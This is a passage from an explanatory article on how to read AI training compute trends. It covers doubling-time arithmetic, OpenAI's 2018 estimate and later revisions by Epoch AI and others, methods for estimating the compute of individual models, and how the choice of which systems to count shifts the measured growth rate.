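# How to Read AI Training Compute Trends: Doubling Times, Sample Selection and Extrapolation

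## Training compute, doubling times and OpenAI's 2018 claim

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Most current systems are neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the network does well on its training examples, and each adjustment requires additions and multiplications.

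By convention, the figure covers only the final training run, which produces the finished system. Developers also use a good deal of compute before that run, on experiments and failed attempts, and after it, when people use the system. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that the earlier compute is left out because researchers seldom publish how much they used.

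Algorithms and data also drive AI progress, but compute is much easier to measure, so researchers who track the field tend to start there. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the present interest in deep learning, took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train. The largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, a billion times more, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Researchers disagree widely about how fast training compute has grown. Since 2018 they have published doubling times ranging from 3.4 months to two years or more, often from overlapping data.

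### Units and conversions

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is measured in FLOP because it is a quantity of work, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the work and "FLOPS" for the speed, so a reader who misses the capital S will mistake one quantity for the other.

In 2018 the usual unit was larger, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that a standard laptop would need about a year to perform that many operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

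An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A doubling time is the number of months a quantity takes to double. If compute grows by a factor g each year, it goes through log₂(g) doublings in twelve months, and the doubling time T in months is

T = 12 / log₂(g)

If compute grows 11.5x a year, it doubles log₂(11.5) = 3.52 times a year, or once every 12 / 3.52 = 3.4 months. The table shows doubling times for other growth rates, calculated the same way. Its last row is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

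| Growth per year (g) | Doublings per year, log₂(g) | Doubling time (T) | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5x | 3.52 | 3.4 months | 1.06 | 2.8 years |
| 5x | 2.32 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 4.3 years |
| 4.2x | 2.07 | 5.8 months | 0.62 | 4.8 years |
| 2.3x | 1.20 | 10 months | 0.36 | 8.3 years |
| 1.41x | 0.50 | 24 months | 0.15 | 20 years |

Rounding makes these conversions less precise. A reported rate of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year could be rounded from anything between 0.55 and 0.65, which means a doubling time anywhere from 6.6 down to 5.6 months. Converting a confidence interval also swaps its ends, because faster growth means a shorter doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives the current growth rate for the largest language models as 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval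 of 4x to 6x. The doubling time is then 5.2 months, with an interval from 4.6 months (at 6x) to 6.0 months (at 4x).

### The analysis of May 2018

The modern argument starts with OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on 16 May 2018. They charted 15 results, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind systems that learned board games by playing against themselves. They included a result if it was relatively well known, used a lot of compute for its time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

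Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the network directly where they could. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their running time and about a third of their rated speed, the share they assumed went to useful work. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The line of best fit through the 15 points had a doubling time of 3.43 months, according to the original caption. The text at first rounded this to 3.5, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records that wording as it stood the day after publication. OpenAI later changed the figure to 3.4. It also changed the Moore's law growth it compared with the 300,000-fold rise, from 12-fold (an 18-month doubling time) to 7-fold (a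 two-year doubling time). Both 3.4 and 3.5 months are still cited, but the difference hardly matters, since it amounts to a factor of 1.5 over six years.

OpenAI said the trend described "the largest AI training runs", but its chart included some small runs and left out larger ones. DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, is on the chart at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times less than the older AlexNet. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, but OpenAI left it off the chart and put it in an appendix of important results that had used only modest compute.

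Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth in training compute partly to faster chips, but mostly to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training). From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new methods for splitting up the work and Google's specialised AI chips made even larger training runs possible.

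In 2018, OpenAI expected the growth in training compute to continue. The largest training runs at the time used hardware that had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. So although OpenAI thought cost and physics would eventually limit the growth, it also thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

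OpenAI based its policy conclusion on this growth rate. If compute rises tenfold a year and more compute tends to improve performance, systems far beyond those of 2018 might be only a few years off. OpenAI argued that even a reasonable chance of this made it critical to start work on safety and on malicious use at once. According to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) was plausible. Garfinkel and Carey (2018) both disputed what the trend implied, without challenging the 3.5-month doubling time. Garfinkel argued that the same data could as easily support the opposite conclusion. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* objected that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable.

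### Two points give the headline

Two of the 15 systems are enough to get this doubling time. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, which is 61 months later. A 300,000-fold rise is log₂(300,000) = 18.2 doublings, and 61 divided by 18.2 is 3.35 months. The other thirteen systems barely change the result. This isn't improper, since the points at the ends of any straight-line fit affect its slope most, but it means the rate depends heavily on where the series happened to start and stop.

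Even large errors in the individual compute estimates change the doubling time only modestly. If OpenAI's estimate was three times too high for AlexNet and three times too low for AlphaGo Zero, or the reverse, the estimated ratio between them would be off by a factor of nine, but the true doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

The choice of end date has a larger effect. GPT-3 came out in late May 2020 and used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 19.2 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months. Keeping the same starting point and calculation but ending 31 months later therefore lowers the growth rate from OpenAI's 11.5x a year to 5.7x.

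Reproducing OpenAI's comparison with Moore's law raises a smaller version of the same problem. With a two-year doubling time, a 7-fold rise takes about 67 months, which fits the time from AlexNet to the post's publication. Over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the rise would be 5.8-fold.

### The addendum of November 2019

In November 2019 OpenAI, with Girish Sastry as lead author, extended the series back to 1959 by adding 11 older systems, the first of which was the perceptron, a simple neural network. Compute in these systems doubled about every two years, in step with Moore's law, until 2012. OpenAI therefore described two eras. Until 2012 researchers used whatever compute a typical computer of the day could provide, and afterwards they bought far more of it each year. The booms and busts of AI funding had little visible effect on the older data, but the chart covered only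 systems that learn from examples, which excluded the rule-based expert systems that attracted much of the early investment.

OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its estimates for older systems, because many early papers omit the details needed for more precision. Over such a long period, these errors have little effect on the doubling time. Compute that doubles every two years for 53 years doubles more than 26 times, so a tenfold error at one end would move the doubling time only to 21 or 27 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) later found a similar doubling time of 21.3 months, using 19 systems published between 1952 and 2010.

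This time OpenAI drew a different policy lesson, that governments should consider more funding for academic researchers because some kinds of AI research were becoming more expensive. Hao (2019) reported the contrast between the eras for *MIT Technology Review* in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before*. The "seven times" in the title is the ratio of the two doubling times, 24 months and 3.4 months, which correspond to annual growth of 1.41x and 11.5x.

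### What depends on the rate

Epoch AI concluded in 2022 that many analyses built on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two. A difference in doubling time compounds, so six years of growth with a doubling time of 3.4 months ends more than 400 times higher than six years with a doubling time of 5.8 months.

Long-range forecasts depend on the growth rate they assume. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, for example, compares projected training runs with researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which are estimates, based on the brain and evolution, of how much computation it might take to train a system with human-level abilities. The projection assumed that training compute would double about every six months for another 8 to 18 years and then return to Moore's law. Under these assumptions, the largest runs would pass Cotra's median estimate around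 August 2046. A different growth rate in the first phase would move that date by years.

Budgets are even more sensitive to the assumed doubling time. Lohn and Musser calculated what training would cost at Google's cloud rates if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. They found that by 2026 a single training run would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States, and that falling chip prices would delay this by less than a year. They took this as a sign that the trend could not continue. Actual spending grew far more slowly. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4x a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the rate at 3.5x.

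Some laws use training compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was five doublings below that threshold. If compute doubled every 3.4 months from GPT-3's release in May 2020, the first model would be expected to cross the threshold in October 2021. The expected date would be October 2022 with a doubling time of 5.8 months and July 2024 with one of ten months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A legislator who sets a threshold is therefore also choosing, based on some assumed growth rate, how soon the law will cover the first developer and how quickly it will cover the rest.

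### The published rates

In 2021, researchers began to publish growth rates that differed from OpenAI's. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added seven later systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled in three years. Sevilla and colleagues then compiled data on 123 systems and fitted one line to most of them and another to "large-scale" models, which used far more compute than anything else published around the same time. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and data to May 2024.

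| Source | Period | Sample | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2018 | 15 well-known, compute-heavy results | 3.4 months (first given as 3.5) |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 1959–2012 | 11 older systems | about 24 months |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 2018–2021 | largest runs; OpenAI's 15 plus 7 | more than 36 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1952–2010 | 19 milestone systems | 21.3 months |
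| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010–2022 | 72 regular-scale systems | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2015–2022 | 16 large-scale systems | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, data to May 2024 | 2010–2024 | notable models | 5.9 months (4.1x a year) |
| Epoch AI, data to May 2024 | 2018–2024 | ten largest at release, without two AlphaGo systems | 5.8 months (4.2x a year) |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | since 2020 | largest language models | 5.2 months (5x a year) |

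The estimates differ more because of four decisions each author had to make than because of arithmetic. One is how to count compute, which involves converting a paper's description of its chips and training time into FLOP and deciding whether to include anything beyond the final training run. Another is which systems to include. In Epoch AI's data to May 2024, training compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010, while training compute for notable language models alone grew 9.5x a year from June 2017.

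Authors also differ on how many trends there are. OpenAI fitted one trend from 2012 onwards, and Sevilla and colleagues fitted two. When their dataset is limited to OpenAI's years and treated as a single trend, though, it gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Forecasts based on the 3.4-month rate differ too. OpenAI thought in 2018 that the trend could well continue for several more years, while Lohn and Musser thought in 2022 that it would break well before 2026, if it had not already.

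## Estimating how much compute one system used

Few developers publish the training compute of their systems, so most points on a compute chart are estimates. Researchers still make these estimates mainly as OpenAI did in 2018, either by counting the network's operations or by working from the chips used and how long they ran.

### Counting operations

A neural network learns from each example in two stages. In the forward pass, the computer runs the example through the network and gets an answer. In the backward pass, it works back from the error in that answer to find how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per connection in the network, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the computer has to calculate two sets of corrections for each layer. Training on one example therefore takes about six operations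 per connection.

In a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on all of its text, the number of connections is close to the number of parameters. The examples are tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. This gives the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Compute FLOPs*, an online reference page. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which agrees with the published 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

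The rule needs adjusting for some designs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. Image-recognition networks often reuse the same parameters across a picture, so they have far more connections than parameters. For unusual designs, researchers add up the operations layer by layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* does this for the original transformer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI's figure of 0.089 petaflop/s-days equals 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, about 10% higher.

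Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count them as two. Confusing these units is a common mistake, and it makes a compute estimate wrong by a factor of two.

### Working from the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the network:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Epoch AI's worked example is Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI reported that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation. The estimate is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × (125 × 10^12) FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

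OpenAI supplied only the chip type and the number of chip-days. Epoch AI had to guess the utilisation and the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the V100 reaches 125 × 10^12 operations per second only with a 16-bit format. Epoch AI assumed that a large company would have used that format in 2020. MedBERT's developers did not report the number format or chip settings for their medical language model, so the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of four.

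Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI collected reported rates of 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's translation model GShard and 56.5% for its dialogue model LaMDA. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. An estimator who assumed 30% for LaMDA would get about half the true training compute.

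If a paper doesn't name its chips, Epoch AI's 2022 guide recommends using the average speed of the chips in other papers from the same year. This is sensible for a single system, but it builds a trend into the dataset, because the assumed speed generally rises with the publication date regardless of which chips the developer used.

### How far the two methods disagree

OpenAI ran both methods on several of the systems in its 2018 chart. The table gives the results in petaflop/s-days.

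| System | Counting operations | From hardware | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

Epoch AI made the same comparison for a few models in 2022 and found differences of at most 1.7x. It recommends counting operations where possible, since utilisation is hard to estimate.

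Sevilla and colleagues allowed for each compute estimate being off by up to a factor of two. They included this error in the uncertainty of their growth rates by using a bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew 1,000 random resamples of their systems, multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, and fitted a new line each time. The middle 95% of the resulting growth rates gave their confidence interval.

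Errors of this kind largely cancel out. If 72 systems are spread evenly over twelve years and each compute estimate is off by a random factor between ½ and 2, the fitted slope typically shifts by about 0.006 orders of magnitude a year. Sevilla and colleagues' slope for regular-scale systems was about 0.6, so the shift is around 1%. For their 16 large-scale systems, the shift is about 6%, which is small compared with the confidence interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months for that doubling time. Most of that uncertainty arises because there are so few systems and they lie far from any straight line.

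The bootstrap assumes that the errors are independent. An error that all the estimates share, and that changes over time, would change the slope of the fitted line. A trend in utilisation could cause such an error. Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 of the frontier models released since 2018. Among these, utilisation rose by about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x, but Epoch AI considers the evidence for a rise weak. If utilisation rose at that rate and researchers estimated every system from its hardware assuming constant utilisation, true growth of 4.6x a year would look like 4.2x.

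The factor of two is also probably optimistic for the dataset as a whole, because researchers can compare the methods only when a developer has described both the network and the hardware, and those systems are the easiest to estimate.

### GPT-3 against AlphaGo Zero

A factor-of-two error in the estimate for one system hardly affects a trend line through dozens of systems, but it matters a lot when an argument depends on only two systems. Lyzhov's claim that growth had stalled depends heavily on how the training compute of AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 compares. AlphaGo Zero set the record in October 2017, and GPT-3 came out 31 months later.

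Sevilla and colleagues report that Lyzhov put GPT-3's training compute at 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's. In the early Epoch AI dataset behind their own paper, AlphaGo Zero held the record for training compute until August 2021, so GPT-3 must have ranked below it. OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-3 used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* reported OpenAI's 2018 estimate for AlphaGo Zero as about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, and the figure for GPT-3 is 3,640.

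The disagreement is almost entirely about AlphaGo Zero, since GPT-3's compute can be calculated from its parameter and token counts with little error. OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero converts to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Lyzhov's ratio implies about 2.1 × 10^23, and the early Epoch AI dataset must have had a figure above 3.1 × 10^23.

AlphaGo Zero's training compute is hard to estimate because the system learned by playing against itself, which left no fixed body of training text to count. Outsiders have to infer much of what they need. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, for example, assumes an average of 211 moves per game and deduces that a three-day run needed 1,595 machines with a total of 6,380 of Google's TPU chips. DeepMind also ran a larger version for about 40 days, with 29 million games and a network with twice as many layers.

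| Basis for the comparison | GPT-3 ÷ AlphaGo Zero | Doubling time over the 31 months |
|---|---|---|
| Early Epoch AI dataset | below 1 | none, since compute fell |
| Lyzhov | 1.5 | 53 months |
| OpenAI's figures | 2.0 | 31 months |

The choice of estimate therefore determines whether the record fell, rose a little or doubled. Lyzhov's statement that the largest run had grown by less than one doubling is correct under two of the three estimates and narrowly wrong under OpenAI's. But under all three, growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 was far below the 2018 trend. Over those 31 months, compute would have risen about 550-fold with a doubling time of 3.4 months, and 40-fold even with one of 5.8 months. OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero would have to be more than 250 times too high for GPT-3 to be on the 3.4-month path from AlphaGo Zero.

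*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, took GPT-3 as evidence that the 3.4-month doubling trend had "held steady", because GPT-3 reached the predicted range of thousands of petaflop/s-days. But AlphaGo Zero had almost reached that range in 2017, and extending the trend from there gives about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020, far more than GPT-3 used.

The choice of starting point affects the estimated growth rate more than the exact ratio does. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of training compute for its date, so growth up to GPT-3 looks much slower when measured from AlphaGo Zero than from AlexNet.

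### What to count

OpenAI and Epoch AI both aim to count only the final training run. Epoch AI includes pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large general dataset, even when someone other than the system's developer did it. It leaves out the runs in which researchers tried different settings, partly because reproducing the finished system wouldn't require repeating them. Its database records fine-tuning, a later and usually smaller round of training, in a separate column.

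It isn't always clear what belongs to the final run. OpenAI's 2018 chart includes Neural Architecture Search, in which a program designed networks by training 12,800 of them and learning which designs worked. OpenAI counted all 12,800, for a total of 22 petaflop/s-days. Training one such network took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of AlexNet's compute. If people had tried the 12,800 designs by hand, OpenAI's rule would have excluded nearly all of them as experiments.

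Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does, raises a similar problem for current language models. Developers use it in post-training, the phase after pre-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so an estimator could ignore post-training. This changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

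A researcher who multiplies parameters by pre-training tokens will miss all of this, and the missing amount is hard to estimate. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI used a range of 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

Training compute is even harder to count when a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. One reason to include it is that the smaller model would be worse without the generated text. But if one large model writes data for ten smaller ones, adding its full training compute to each total would count the same operations ten times.

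Whether to count the compute used to generate training data also affects older comparisons. The outside estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute includes 6,380 chips that played the games it trained on. People wrote most of GPT-3's training data, so producing that text adds no compute to its total. Leaving out data generation would therefore lower AlphaGo Zero's total considerably and make the growth up to GPT-3 look faster.

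### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Experiments can use far more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI relied mainly on press reports to estimate how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending on rented compute.

| Use of compute | OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Training | $3 billion |
| Research | $2 billion |
| Running models for users (inference) | $1.8 billion |

The research figure depends on an accounting assumption. The reports gave $1 billion for research compute, "amortized" over several years, meaning OpenAI spread the cost across those years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it doubled the amount to $2 billion. It then combined training and research compute into a single figure of $5 billion for research and development, because it didn't know how OpenAI separated the two.

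To see how much of this went to final runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably the largest. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, or 8% of the $5 billion. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments.

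The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They probably also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Neither problem is large enough to make a $390 million run the main part of a $5 billion budget.

Compute for final training runs grows at the same rate as total research compute as long as it stays a steady share of that total. If the share falls, final runs can shrink while the developer's total compute keeps growing. Epoch AI thinks this happened with GPT-5.

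### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had historically increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT model. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that the total compute for developing it, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

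Epoch AI begins its explanation with post-training, estimating that new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind. These numbers are rough, and the saving varies between tests. In a footnote, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million.

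This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training a larger model takes more compute, more experiments and good training tasks, which are slow to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

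Outsiders inferred this account, and they are least certain about OpenAI's motives. It explains how the final run could shrink while the research budget grew, which OpenAI simply giving up on scale would not explain. Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger runs once post-training became too large a share of the total to keep growing so fast. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

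### Estimating closed models

Researchers can also estimate training compute when a developer publishes almost nothing, as with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI inferred the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in a common 16-bit format (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026). The middle of Epoch AI's ranges and 40% utilisation give about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. The low end of every range and 30% utilisation give 0.9 × 10^26, while the high end and 50% give 7 × 10^26.

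When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a closed model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and combines the estimates. For leading language models from 2024, it used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because an inefficient model needs more compute to reach the same score.

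This method is least reliable when training techniques change. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute, so curves fitted to older models would have overestimated GPT-5's compute. The estimates also can't be used to study whether compute improves benchmark scores, because they are derived by assuming that it does. Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

Epoch AI's database labels each entry by its uncertainty, as a 90% interval:

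| Label | Range around the estimate |
|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way |
| Likely | 10x either way |
| Speculative | 31x either way |

Epoch AI labels an estimate from fully reported hardware "Confident" even if the researcher has to assume the utilisation. It labels GPT-4 "Speculative" because it relied on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. The label describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

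Such wide ranges make comparisons between individual models almost useless. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and its estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP implies a doubling time of 5.7 months. If the estimate is 31 times too low, the doubling time is 3.1 months, and if it is 31 times too high, the doubling time is 33 months. That range includes nearly every rate published since 2018. A fit to many models is much more reliable, but only if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

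Secrecy can also keep a model out of the data. Sevilla and colleagues warned in 2022 that their dataset favoured academic publications, and listed undisclosed large models as one possible reason for the slower growth they found among large-scale systems. If companies have become more secretive about their biggest training runs, the fitted growth rate will be too low.

Much of the new evidence for 2026 is about companies and chips instead of individual models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a database of more than 3,700 models, updated on 24 November 2026, but its recent studies mostly cover spending, chip sales and data centres. One study estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total doesn't separate final training runs from experiments and the cost of serving users. Final runs would have cost about $500 million if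 they made up 5% of the total, or about $2 billion if they made up 20%.

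## Choosing which systems to count

The choice of which systems to include in the fit can change the estimated growth rate far more than errors in individual compute estimates do. In May 2024, Epoch AI got rates between 3.7x and 10.9x a year from a single database by selecting systems in different ways.

### The selection rules

The broadest rule in common use is to count any system that influenced the field. Sevilla and colleagues called these "milestone" systems and required them to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. A milestone also needed some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or a place in the history of the field. Epoch AI uses similar criteria for its "notable models". This rule measures compute across influential research as a whole, so it includes systems trained with little compute as well as those trained with a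 lot. For example, Epoch AI's entries from March 2023 include both GPT-4, trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and DiT-XL/2, an image generator trained with 35,000 times less.

At the other extreme, a researcher can count only record-setters, the systems that used more compute than every system before them. This tracks the largest training run to date but leaves very few points. Sevilla and colleagues had 26 for the seventy years to 2022, after leaving out two AlphaGo systems. They advised against fitting lines to record-setters because a single unusually large project can dominate the result.

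Other rules track the upper edge of the field using more data points. *Scaling AI* (Lohn 2023) counts every system that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder. Epoch AI counts a system as a "frontier model" if it was among the ten largest released up to that date.

The 2022 paper used a statistical threshold for its large-scale group. For each system, Sevilla and colleagues took the logarithm of its compute, C, and compared it with the logarithms for systems published around the same time:

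Z = (log C − average of log C for nearby systems) / standard deviation of log C for nearby systems

A system with a Z of 0.76 or more after 2016 counted as large-scale. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, the top 22% would qualify. The paper gives the window for "nearby" as 1.5 years in one place and two years in another, so anyone repeating the analysis will have to choose between them. It also drops systems with a Z below −2, which removed five of the 123, mostly from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek.

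Sevilla and colleagues first chose the large-scale systems by eye from the chart and then set the threshold to match. They acknowledge this and name 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the line. They also tried lower thresholds for 2016–2022. The large-scale group's training compute doubled every 10.3 months at a threshold of 0.76, every 10.7 months at 0.6 and every 11.6 months at 0.54, while that of the remaining systems doubled every 6.0 to 6.7 months. So the exact cut-off has little effect on the doubling times. But this doesn't show that the large systems form a separate category, since any cut-off will divide the points into an upper and a lower group.

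A researcher can also narrow the sample by subject or by developer, for instance to language models or to one company's models.

### The effect on one database

Epoch AI applied most of these rules to its data in May 2024. The doubling times in the table follow from its growth rates.

| Systems counted | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
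| Z of 0.76 or more | from 2010 | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x | 6.4 months |
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Running top ten | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x | 5.0 months |
| Meta's top models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x | 4.2 months |
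| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | from June 2017 | 10.0x | 8.3x to 12.0x | 3.6 months |
| Five flagship GPT models | GPT series | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x | 3.5 months |

The intervals account for chance variation in which systems were sampled, but not for the choice of rule for selecting systems. That is why the intervals for notable models and the running top ten don't overlap, even though both come from the same database. After five years, a forecast that assumes growth of 9.5x a year is 67 times higher than one that assumes 4.1x.

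Using a cut-off other than ten makes almost no difference to the measured growth rate. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty, and the rates for 2010 to May 2024 all fell between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. In a later study with data to January 2025, Epoch AI also tried counting only the single largest model at each date. By that measure, growth since late 2021 was 4.2x a year outside China and 3.1x in China, compared with 4.8x and 2.9x for the top ten.

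The five GPT models illustrate the problem with fitting a trend to a tiny sample. According to the estimates in Epoch AI's list, GPT-2 used about 100 times as much compute as the first GPT and came out eight months later. GPT-3 followed 15 months after that with a 160-fold increase, but the next 68-fold increase, to GPT-4, took 34 months. A straight line through these models averages the very fast early growth with the slower growth that followed. Epoch AI notes that a slowing trend would fit better, and prefers the 5.3x it found for OpenAI's top models overall.

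### How a rule can bias the growth rate

To see how the main biases work, suppose developers publish a small, a medium and a large system every year for five years, and the training compute for each size grows tenfold a year.

| Year | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

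A log-linear fit to all fifteen systems gives the true rate of 10x a year.

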